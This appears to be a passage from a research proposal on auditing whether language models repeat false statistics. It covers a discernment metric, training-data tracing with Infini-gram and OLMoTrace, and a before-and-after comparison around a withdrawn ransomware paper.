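Suppose a model asserts 80 percent of the true figures and 50 percent of the false ones, so its discernment, the difference between the two, is 30 points. With a warning in the prompt, it asserts 40 percent of the true figures and 20 percent of the false ones. It now repeats fewer false figures, but its discernment has fallen to 20 points because the share of true figures it asserts dropped by more.

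The audit should include a model with published training data, such as OLMo, so that researchers can connect its answers to the training text. Infini-gram counts how often an exact string of words occurs in a very large corpus, and OLMoTrace finds passages in an OLMo model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. Researchers could use these tools to count the pages that make each claim and the pages that debunk it, then check whether models repeat a claim less often when a larger share of the pages about it debunk it.

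Software can't do all of this counting, because an exact search for "60 percent of small businesses" would miss "six in ten small firms" and would count Nextgov's investigation of the claim as a copy of it. People would have to read a sample of the matches for each figure. They should also compare claims that appear equally often, because the most repeated figures tend to attract the most debunking.

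The ransomware paper allows another comparison. If a model's training data ended in September 2025, it could have included the paper and the articles that promoted it, but not the news of its withdrawal in November. A later model from the same developer could have been trained on all of these. If the later model rejects the 80 percent figure but still repeats other false ones, the published criticism is a likely reason. But developers change many things between models, so a firm answer would require training two copies of one model, with the debunking pages in the training data for only one.
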